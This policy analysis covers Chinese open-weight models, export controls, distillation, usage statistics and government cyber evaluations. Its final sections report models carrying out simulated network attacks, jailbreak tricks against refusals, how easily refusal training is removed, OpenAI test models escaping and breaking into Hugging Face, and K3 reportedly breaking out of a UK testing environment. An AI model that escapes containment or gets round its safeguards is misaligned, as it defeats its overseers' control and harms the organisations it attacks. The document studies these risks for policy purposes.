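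Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown in Shanghai in July 2026, links up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one computer. Graylin thinks this is an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less useful for lowering the cost of each answer. So even if the SuperPoD succeeds, Chinese companies might still struggle to serve their customers.

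Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist who contributed to the same report. This is the best evidence so far that Chinese hardware can produce a strong model. Z.ai has more reason than most to try because it is on the US trade blacklist. Triolo expects Moonshot to keep its main training runs on Nvidia hardware for as long as it can get thousands of the latest chips, because Nvidia's software is more mature and its chips are proven at that scale. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba would first move other work to Huawei, such as serving users and adjusting finished models.

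Supply is another obstacle. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," Triolo said in a story published by Egypt Independent. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it harder for China's factories to produce more. Domestic chips therefore probably explain little of China's progress so far, though they could explain much more in a few years. If the goal is to deny China advanced chips, restricting chipmaking equipment matters at least as much as restricting finished chips, because a ban on Nvidia's products becomes less effective once Huawei can make good substitutes in large numbers.

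### American chips abroad

Chinese companies still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which they reach through partners outside China, according to Graylin and colleagues. Moonshot's access to these chips is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, an export-controlled Blackwell chip, but includes no reply from Moonshot or Nvidia. Triolo mentions a similar allegation, which places the chips in Southeast Asia.

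Even if the allegation is true, Moonshot may not have broken the law, since Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. Smuggling chips, however, is illegal. Stewart (2026) explains in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's economists compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for signs of it. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch doesn't prove that anyone smuggled chips, but it fits the pattern of known cases.

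Some Chinese commentators treat K3 as proof that containment failed. If Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand, K3 does show that the controls leaked, but the company evidently found American chips so hard to replace that it went abroad to use them.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate the harm because it wants Washington to relent, but it also has investors to reassure, so the estimate deserves some weight.

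Longer intervals between releases would increase a laboratory's average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose every model is two months behind when it is released. With six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next one and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. Other laboratories would fill some of the gap with their own models, but many of them also depend on foreign chips.

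### Distillation

American laboratories say that Chinese developers also catch up by distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July and accused Chinese rivals of closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train K3. Americans often call this "adversarial distillation", as the think tank SCSP does in the title of its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026).

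Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, gives a developer some of the benefit of American chips without access to them. Anthropic uses the computing power needed to build a model that can solve hard problems, and a rival pays only for the solutions and for training on them. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, says the spread of distillation in China could undercut the chip controls.

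The Decoder finds indirect support for the accusation in K3's uneven abilities. K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks, and Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a rival could not easily copy that skill. But K3 is also weak at very hard mathematics, which Anthropic has no safety reason to block. Moonshot may instead have worked harder on the everyday coding and office tasks that customers pay for.

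The dates also limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. By scaling01's count, Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time because of the June licensing order. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training but could hardly have affected the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but "nothing close to the whole story", which fits these dates.

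Chinese replies mostly defend the practice or object to the word "theft". In May, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" that American companies had turned into a security threat, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against it. The Global Times editorial on K3 accused the West of double standards because Western companies train on public data from worldwide sources, including China, and call that legitimate. The editorial also said that copying could never have produced K3's architecture.

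The point about architecture is fair, because a model's answers don't reveal how its layers fit together, and Moonshot had published its own experiments on that. The charge of double standards is also partly fair, at least against companies that trained on other people's writing without asking. But it doesn't show how much Chinese developers depend on American models, because the legality of a technique doesn't determine how much it contributed to K3's ability.

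Supporters of denying China chips see distillation as a gap that chip rules cannot close. If American companies could stop it, Chinese laboratories would have to do more of the work with their own computing power, so a chip shortage would hurt them more.

### What China would have released with more chips

Nobody can observe the models that Chinese laboratories would have released with free access to chips. A comparison with the years before the controls would help a little, but there is hardly anything from those years to compare. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, but the first controls came earlier, in October 2022. The controls could account for half a year of that lag, or China could have been seven months behind without them.

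Money is one reason to suspect that Moonshot would have been behind even without the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the labs' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. According to Stewart, six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Moonshot's annualized revenue is about $1 billion and Anthropic's is $65 billion, so Moonshot could not have matched Anthropic's purchases even if it had been free to buy the same chips. But Moonshot is short of money partly because it is short of chips. In July it turned away paying customers it could not serve, and with more chips it would have had more revenue and probably more investment.

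Beijing has also caused some of the shortage. In January 2026, after President Trump had agreed to sales of the H200, Chinese authorities told customs agents to block imports of the chip and told companies not to buy it unless necessary, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. American policy is therefore only part of the reason Chinese laboratories lacked chips after that, and repealing every American rule would not guarantee that they got them.

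Chinese developers have said fairly consistently that computing power limits them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said so in 2024 and again, according to the leaked transcript, in May 2026. Moonshot has now said that a lack of computing power limits its release schedule. These statements don't show how many months of delay the controls have caused, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls had no effect. The controls have probably delayed Chinese models somewhat, but not enough to keep Chinese laboratories from publishing models only a few months behind American ones.

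Another unknown is what would happen if American companies used their lead to slow down, as Amodei proposes. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those built on domestic chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or other routes. If most of China's recent progress is homegrown, Chinese laboratories would continue at nearly the same speed and soon overtake an American industry that had paused. If they depend heavily on new American models to learn from, a pause would slow them down too, and today's lead would last longer than the lag figures suggest.

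The November rule on rented computing power may provide better evidence. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, so any effect on new models should start to appear later that year. That effect will be hard to isolate, because Huawei is releasing its new system and American companies are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. Still, Moonshot has made a prediction that outsiders can check. If it loses its foreign chips and still publishes a major model every six months, each about two months behind the frontier, the case for denying chips will look much weaker.

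## How widely the models are used and who can run them

Chinese models lead the download counts by a wide margin, but most downloads are of small models. Few organisations own enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, though Chinese supporters of open release and Americans worried about proliferation both tend to assume that people can use a model once its weights are online.

### Ten billion downloads

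At a press conference on 20 July 2026, Wang Weiming of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that global downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports the figure but does not explain how the ministry arrived at it. Two days later, Zuo cited it as evidence that American technological dominance was weakening.

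*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so ten billion downloads does not mean ten billion users. Many of these requests are automated. A company that tests its program every night may fetch the same small model each time, adding 365 downloads in a year. A cloud company may add only one download by fetching a large model once and serving a million customers from its copy. The count therefore tends to exaggerate the use of small models and can understate the use of large ones.

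The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that turns sentences into numbers so that a computer can compare them, was downloaded 1.55 billion times from Hugging Face in seven months. Alibaba's whole Qwen family had about 2 billion downloads on the same site in 2026, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

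Alibaba says its Qwen models have been downloaded more than 3 billion times. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares that with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the American figures cover only Hugging Face, while Alibaba's also includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen still has nearly five times Google's downloads. Alibaba also reports that other people have adapted Qwen into more than 300,000 derivative models, while Hugging Face's August analysis counted 151,448.

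Lambert and Brand give a better measure of the models people usually have in mind. They tracked about 1,500 general language models and left out narrow tools like all-MiniLM. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. The ministry's figure four months later was almost nine times their Chinese total. It may include downloads from other sites, image and speech models, or versions that users had altered, but nobody outside the ministry can check this without a published method.

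Estimates of China's share vary a great deal, mostly because they are shares of different things.

| Chinese share | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% (US 15.8%) | All downloads on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| 41% | Downloads on Hugging Face | Roughly the year to March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| 56% | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | Cumulative to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
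| 70% | New derivatives of those models | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 73% | Text processed by the most-used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 50% | Text processed by all models on OpenRouter | 3 to 9 August 2026 | Open Source For You |

The first figure looks low partly because individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site, according to Hugging Face's spring report (2026). China leads among open models in every count. Download counts can't be used to compare its models with closed ones such as ChatGPT, whose weights are not available to download.

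### OpenRouter and the 80% of start-ups

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account, includes closed models in its data. It counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Zuo reported in July that Chinese models had led American ones there for 11 weeks in a row. In the week of 3 to 9 August, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of 69 trillion tokens, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* (2026).

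Token counts are better evidence of use than downloads, since someone wanted the output and usually paid for it. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Its count leaves out ChatGPT app users and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Developers who buy through an intermediary, where they can compare dozens of prices, are probably more willing than most to choose a cheap model. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because a program running a long task overnight on a cheap model uses far more tokens than a lawyer asking an expensive model one question.

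OpenRouter's customers also send their text to companies that run the models for them, so the figures are evidence that Chinese models are popular and affordable, but not that users control them. Qwen dominates downloads, but in January 2026 models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi received most of the traffic to open models on OpenRouter.

Zuo also writes that, according to "relevant research", 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open-source models. The number appears to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who was guessing about the companies he sees, not reporting a survey. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* quotes him telling The Economist in 2025 about start-ups: "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model."

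Casado later corrected a common misreading by explaining that the 80% applied to start-ups that use open models, not to all start-ups. If a quarter of start-ups use open models, for example, then 80% of that quarter is 20% of all start-ups. Chen Cun and He Ziyi, writing in a Chinese electronics trade paper, name Casado and report his uncertainty, but they too apply the figure to all AI start-ups seeking funding. The House chairmen's examples of Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor are firmer evidence that American companies use Chinese models, though they don't show how common this is.

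### Singapore, Malaysia, Nairobi and São Paulo

Singapore is the best foreign example. Its government-backed programme, AI Singapore, chose Qwen over Meta's Llama as the base for its latest regional model, according to Choo's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Singapore is rich and could have used an American model. The programme also needed the weights, because it was building its own model on top of them.

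Malaysia said in 2025 that it would base its domestic AI ecosystem on DeepSeek, but this was a statement of intent, and the number of Malaysians using the model may be small. Choo also mentions founders in Nairobi and São Paulo who are building services on Chinese models. These cases show that start-ups in Africa and Latin America can use the models, but not how many do, or whether they run the weights themselves or pay someone else to.

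Much of the spread of Chinese open-weight models may have little to do with downloading. Rai attributes part of Qwen's reach to Alibaba's cloud platform, which sells access to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa. A Kenyan company that uses Qwen this way rents a service from a Chinese supplier, much as it might rent Gemini from Google. It gets the low price and could later switch to its own copy of the weights, but until then Alibaba can cut off its access.

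Hugging Face found that people mostly use models developed in their own region, because those tend to suit their languages and needs. Much of the ministry's "global" total could therefore come from China. Wealthy countries are also building alternatives. South Korea named five national champions in 2025 to develop competitive models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026.

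### The hardware for Kimi K3

Downloading K3 costs nothing, but running it takes a lot of fast memory. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of the model on Hugging Face, it has 2.8 trillion weights, stored mostly as 4-bit numbers. At half a byte each, the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, the chip that the January rule made eligible for Chinese licences, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs about ten H200s just to hold the weights.

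In practice the model needs 12 H200s rather than ten, because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, puts the requirement at about 1,560 gigabytes. A standard server holds eight H200s, so the model needs two servers. It needs still more memory to keep track of each conversation, which can run to a million tokens.

K3's design reduces the amount of calculation needed to run the model, but not the amount of memory. Moonshot divided most of the network into 896 parts, called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always active. Each token therefore uses 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. This suits a cloud company with thousands of customers, whose requests keep all the chips busy. A university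 with 20 users has to buy the same amount of memory and leaves most of it idle.

According to Thunder Compute, running K3 at full speed requires Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or AMD's MI350X. An H200 can hold the weights but has to convert the numbers as it runs. Moonshot's page lists one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory in total, so one such server can hold the model. US rules still presume that sales of such powerful chips to China will be refused, so an American cloud company can run K3, China's best-known open model, at full speed more easily than most Chinese companies can.

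Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. At an assumed $3 an hour each, twelve H200s would cost $36 an hour, or about $26,000 for a month of continuous service. A bank, a ministry or a large technology company can pay that, but most university departments and most of the start-ups that open release is supposed to help can't.

At the same price, running K3 for a weekend costs about $1,700. A school or hospital needs its model every day, but a criminal group might need K3 only long enough to find a way into one company's network. Hardware costs may therefore limit the inclusion Beijing promises more than the misuse American officials fear. A criminal would still need the skill to set up a cluster and a provider who doesn't ask many questions.

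### Smaller models, hosts and falling prices

Most people who run open models choose much smaller ones. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on an ordinary laptop. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Lambert and Brand, who exclude narrow tools, still find that about three-quarters of downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

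Commentaries that cite billions of downloads alongside K3's test scores are mostly describing two different groups of models. Alibaba and Tencent publish models of every size, while Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi publish almost nothing with fewer than 70 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had about as many downloads as all the models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

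The gap in downloads between small and large models is partly misleading, because there are many more small models and automatic testing inflates their counts. Among the ten most popular models in each size group, Hugging Face reports that the typical small one gets only about four times as many downloads as the typical one with more than 100 billion weights. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a benchmark for its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well below theirs. China's lead in downloads depends heavily on Qwen's small models, and an American company that publishes a good large model can still find plenty of users.

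Hugging Face says that models with a few hundred million weights handle search, tagging and document processing, and that people use models with a few billion for coding and reasoning. A clinic or factory may need nothing bigger. These small models are the strongest evidence for the claim about inclusion, because people with modest equipment can own and alter them. They are also well behind frontier models, so they raise much less concern about dangerous capabilities.

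Hobbyists can also run compressed versions of large models on cheaper, ordinary computers using a free program called llama.cpp. Its users have prepared versions of models as large as K3. At two bits per weight, K3 would need about 700 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip, so an enthusiast could buy that much, but the model would answer slowly and probably less well.

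Thunder Compute says a hosted service is the only practical way for most teams to use K3. Customers need an internet connection and a means of payment, and they pay only for the tokens they use. Because the weights are open, several companies can sell the same model, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Luong reports that Chinese laboratories charge far less for their best products than global competitors do. But a host has as much control over its users as Anthropic has over Claude's, so someone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own service gains no control over the model.

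The hardware barrier will probably fall. Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly improvement concerns cost, so applying it to model size gives only a rough illustration. If the number of weights needed to match K3 fell by three-quarters each year, an equally capable model would have 175 billion weights after two years and need about 88 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single H200. People with little hardware would still be behind the frontier, which would have advanced by then, but they and anyone who wanted to misuse the technology could run a model as capable as the one that alarmed investors in July 2026.

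### The June order

The strongest argument for having the weights comes from an American decision about closed models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a company announcement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

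The US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. Mythos 5, which is stronger at cybersecurity, remained limited to approved organisations, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

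An 18-day interruption is a nuisance for a company that can switch to an older Claude model. For a foreign government considering a closed model for public services, the length matters less than Washington's ability to cut off access overnight without giving detailed reasons. An American order could not have cut off access to a copy of GLM or Qwen on a server in Kuala Lumpur in the same way.

Few organisations can run the largest models on their own servers, but open weights still give the others some protection, though weaker, because they can switch hosts. If the US government barred American companies from hosting K3, a developer in São Paulo who used it through an American cloud company could move to a host in another country that runs the same weights, perhaps with few changes to their own software. By contrast, customers who lost access to Fable 5 had to use a different model, because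 no other company could offer Fable 5 without Anthropic's cooperation.

Once someone has downloaded a model, no outsider can switch it off. That independence appeals to Malaysia, but it also removes a safeguard. A government can reasonably want independence from Washington and still worry that everyone else who downloads the model gets the same independence.

### What the user still depends on

*As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes AI diplomacy as a contest over whose technology the world will use and who gains leverage over the countries that depend on it. Beijing can't switch off a model that a country already has, but it could withhold later ones.

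If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing new models, the effect could matter fairly soon. Hugging Face cites research that found active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, because users move on to newer releases. A ministry that downloaded K3 in July could keep using it for years, but the model would fall steadily further behind newer ones. The ministry could then switch to a model from America, Europe or South Korea. AI Singapore chose Qwen over Llama and can choose a different model next time, although it would have to repeat much of the work of adapting it.

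Users also depend on the developers' licences. Stanford HAI found in 2025 that Chinese developers were moving to more generous terms. Alibaba, for example, had limited two of its Qwen 2.5 models to research but released Qwen3 under a licence that allows almost any use. Moonshot has moved to less generous terms with K3, which has its own licence. Thunder Compute says it allows research and "many commercial uses", so a company planning to build a business on K3 would need to check whether the terms cover its use.

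Those who run these models depend mostly on America for chips. Hugging Face says that most open models work best on Nvidia's chips, though Chinese developers increasingly support domestic ones too. Installed chips will keep working, as will downloaded weights. But under the November rule, a Malaysian company that wants to expand its data centre may need the US government's permission to buy the hardware for a free Chinese model. A country in that position that runs a Chinese model on American chips replaces one dependence with two smaller ones, on China for the model and on America for the chips. If it used Huawei's chips instead, it would depend on China for both.

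Users also get a model trained to follow Chinese rules, which require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Choo notes that Chinese models learn to avoid answers that conflict with government policy. Anyone with the weights and the necessary skill can retrain a model to give those answers, and can use much the same methods to remove its refusals to help with weapons. Customers of a hosted service normally get whatever censorship and safeguards the host has left in place.

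A slanted account of Taiwan or Xinjiang is harder to notice than a refusal, especially for people who know little about the subject, and the training data that might explain it are often secret. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. This secrecy isn't unique to China, and American companies also decide what their models will discuss. How much the censorship matters depends on how a model is used. A school that uses Qwen to teach history will probably encounter it, while a Nairobi start-up that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never do so.

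## What the released models can do and how well their safeguards hold

Anyone who rents enough hardware to run Kimi K3 can use whatever skills it has, including any skill at breaking into computers. British and American government testers have measured that skill in several Chinese open-weight models since the summer of 2026. They found the models can carry out large parts of a simulated attack by themselves, though the best closed models are much better at it. They also found the models' built-in safeguards block openly malicious questions more reliably than actual hacking work.

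### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding software flaws and attacking websites. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit technical people who know little about security, such as data analysts, and eight call for ten or more years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older.

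The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking skill even when new. AISI's published range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, while V4 Pro was further behind on this test.

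In 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in internal tests. The gap has probably narrowed, but the new figure is based on two models. Both came out before any open-weight model had matched the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

The simulated company is also an easy target, because nobody defends it and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. But AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them a little.

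Hanna Foerster, a computer science student at Cambridge interviewed for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, attributes much of the danger to the harness, the software that lets a model run programs and work through a task by itself. People can keep improving the harness for a model they have downloaded, so a published model may become better at attacks even though its weights stay the same.

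At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one run of Opus, though V4 Pro would usually get less far. These prices are for hosted services, where the host can watch its customers, so an attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware instead.

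### Kimi K3 in July

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University developed.

ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still has it, along with the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Crashing the program is a weak result. The strongest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

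Kimi K3 scored 32% on a cyberattack benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so small differences in scores mean little, but the gap of more than 40 points between K3 and the top American models is much larger than that variation.

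On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. In a real network, each failure might alert the victim. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try ten of them, so even a low success rate would be useful.

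AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. By 27 July, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that had finished it once. For this one milestone, defenders had less than four months to prepare. The best closed models finish the attack far more reliably, in six or seven runs out of ten.

The testers ran fewer tests on K3 than on the other models because of how Moonshot was hosting it, and the estimate of its overall hacking skill comes from ExploitBench alone. The comparison with American models is also less reassuring than it looks, because the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal therefore chooses between K3 with weak safeguards and an American model with much stronger ones, and K3 may be more useful for some jobs.

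The best closed models have since moved well ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no route deliberately left open by its designers. Two OpenAI models got through it in every completed run, again with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in July, never did. If open-weight models follow with roughly the usual lag, some time in 2027 people will be able to download a model that can break into reasonably well-defended networks.

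### What the refusals stop

A company that runs a closed model applies classifiers, monitoring and bans from its own servers, where it can repair a safeguard if someone defeats it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguard that goes with them is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Users can change the weights, and AISI says they can often reverse this training easily.

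A host can add its own classifiers and monitoring to an open-weight model, and a respectable cloud company may well do so, but nobody can make every host do it.

Chinese developers differ in how much effort they put into refusals. A critic writing for Just Security reports that a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online fraud, whereas American models of similar ability refused almost every time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests that testers wrote, such as requests involving sabotage, even when they added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. These tricks often made its answers less detailed.

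Then CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any bad purpose, and it refused none of them. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. The difference in GLM-5.2's responses is understandable, because a security engineer may need to build the same attack as a criminal to find out how serious a flaw is. A closed provider can at least check who is asking, but when GLM-5.2 runs on a private server, its safeguards can use only the wording of the request.

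The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI asked several models a set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test can't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon. To find that out, researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without the model. The result shows only that Z.ai has put less effort into this safeguard than its American competitors.

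CAISI ran all these tests with the model's trained refusals in place, so they measure how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 by writing clever requests. Someone who alters the weights can get more harmful help from it. Z.ai's better refusals protect mostly against casual misuse by people who run the model unmodified or use it through an ordinary app. This is useful because most people who might be tempted to misuse a model are not experts, but it does little to stop a skilled group.

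*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found in February that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. The warning seems right, because the models that worry the testers most came out later, and the South Korean bank breaches this autumn involved a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Safeguards on closed models also fail in practice. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI to plan attacks, and according to a New York Times report summarised by Semafor, the models they used were mostly closed.

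### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing closed models with their safeguards off when the models broke into Hugging Face, which then turned to GLM-5.2 for help. Chinese commentators cite this episode most often in defence of open weights.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset. When the site's systems processed the dataset, it exploited two weaknesses to run its own code on a Hugging Face machine. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and spread into several internal computer clusters over a weekend, using many thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads from its site.

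Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion when it began using GLM-5.2. It turned to the model after commercial American models blocked its requests, and used it to work out what the attacker had done, which credentials the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys. Hugging Face's staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reports a broader interpretation of the incident from Chen Jing, the think-tank vice president. Chen Jing said the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach, because filters meant to prevent misuse had shut out the defenders. Chen Jing also argued that openness strengthens security by giving security teams more flexibility.

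Chen has a point about the filters, and Hugging Face partly agrees. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. But it also writes that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it has passed its complaint on to the providers. The incident shows that open weights were useful in an emergency to one company with the hardware and staff to run a large model. A small firm without that hardware or staff would have had a harder time following the advice.

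The break-in also suggests that closed weights alone are not enough to keep a dangerous model under control. Nobody had downloaded the OpenAI models, yet they escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI could stop the test and change how it ran the next one. If the attack had come from a downloaded model on a stranger's server, Hugging Face would not have known whom to contact to stop it.

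Researchers have other uses for the weights. AISI needs them for some of its safety research. Foerster told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Even the critic in Just Security concedes that Americans can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware, which protects them from some risks. Researchers can test a downloaded model as much as they like, but they can't find a hidden fault simply by reading trillions of numbers. Private hosting also mainly benefits the person who runs the model, and doesn't protect a company that someone else attacks with it.

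### The charge of politics

*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an American security firm, Frontier Security, said in August that K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. The article also mentions similar breaches involving American companies' models. The Global Times investigation by Gao and Huang treats reports like this one as part of a campaign. Wang Shouyang's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told them that such third-party research has "a strong political function". In this account, company lawyers and directors come to see Chinese models as an uncontrollable risk and avoid them, which gives Washington much of the effect of a ban without issuing one.

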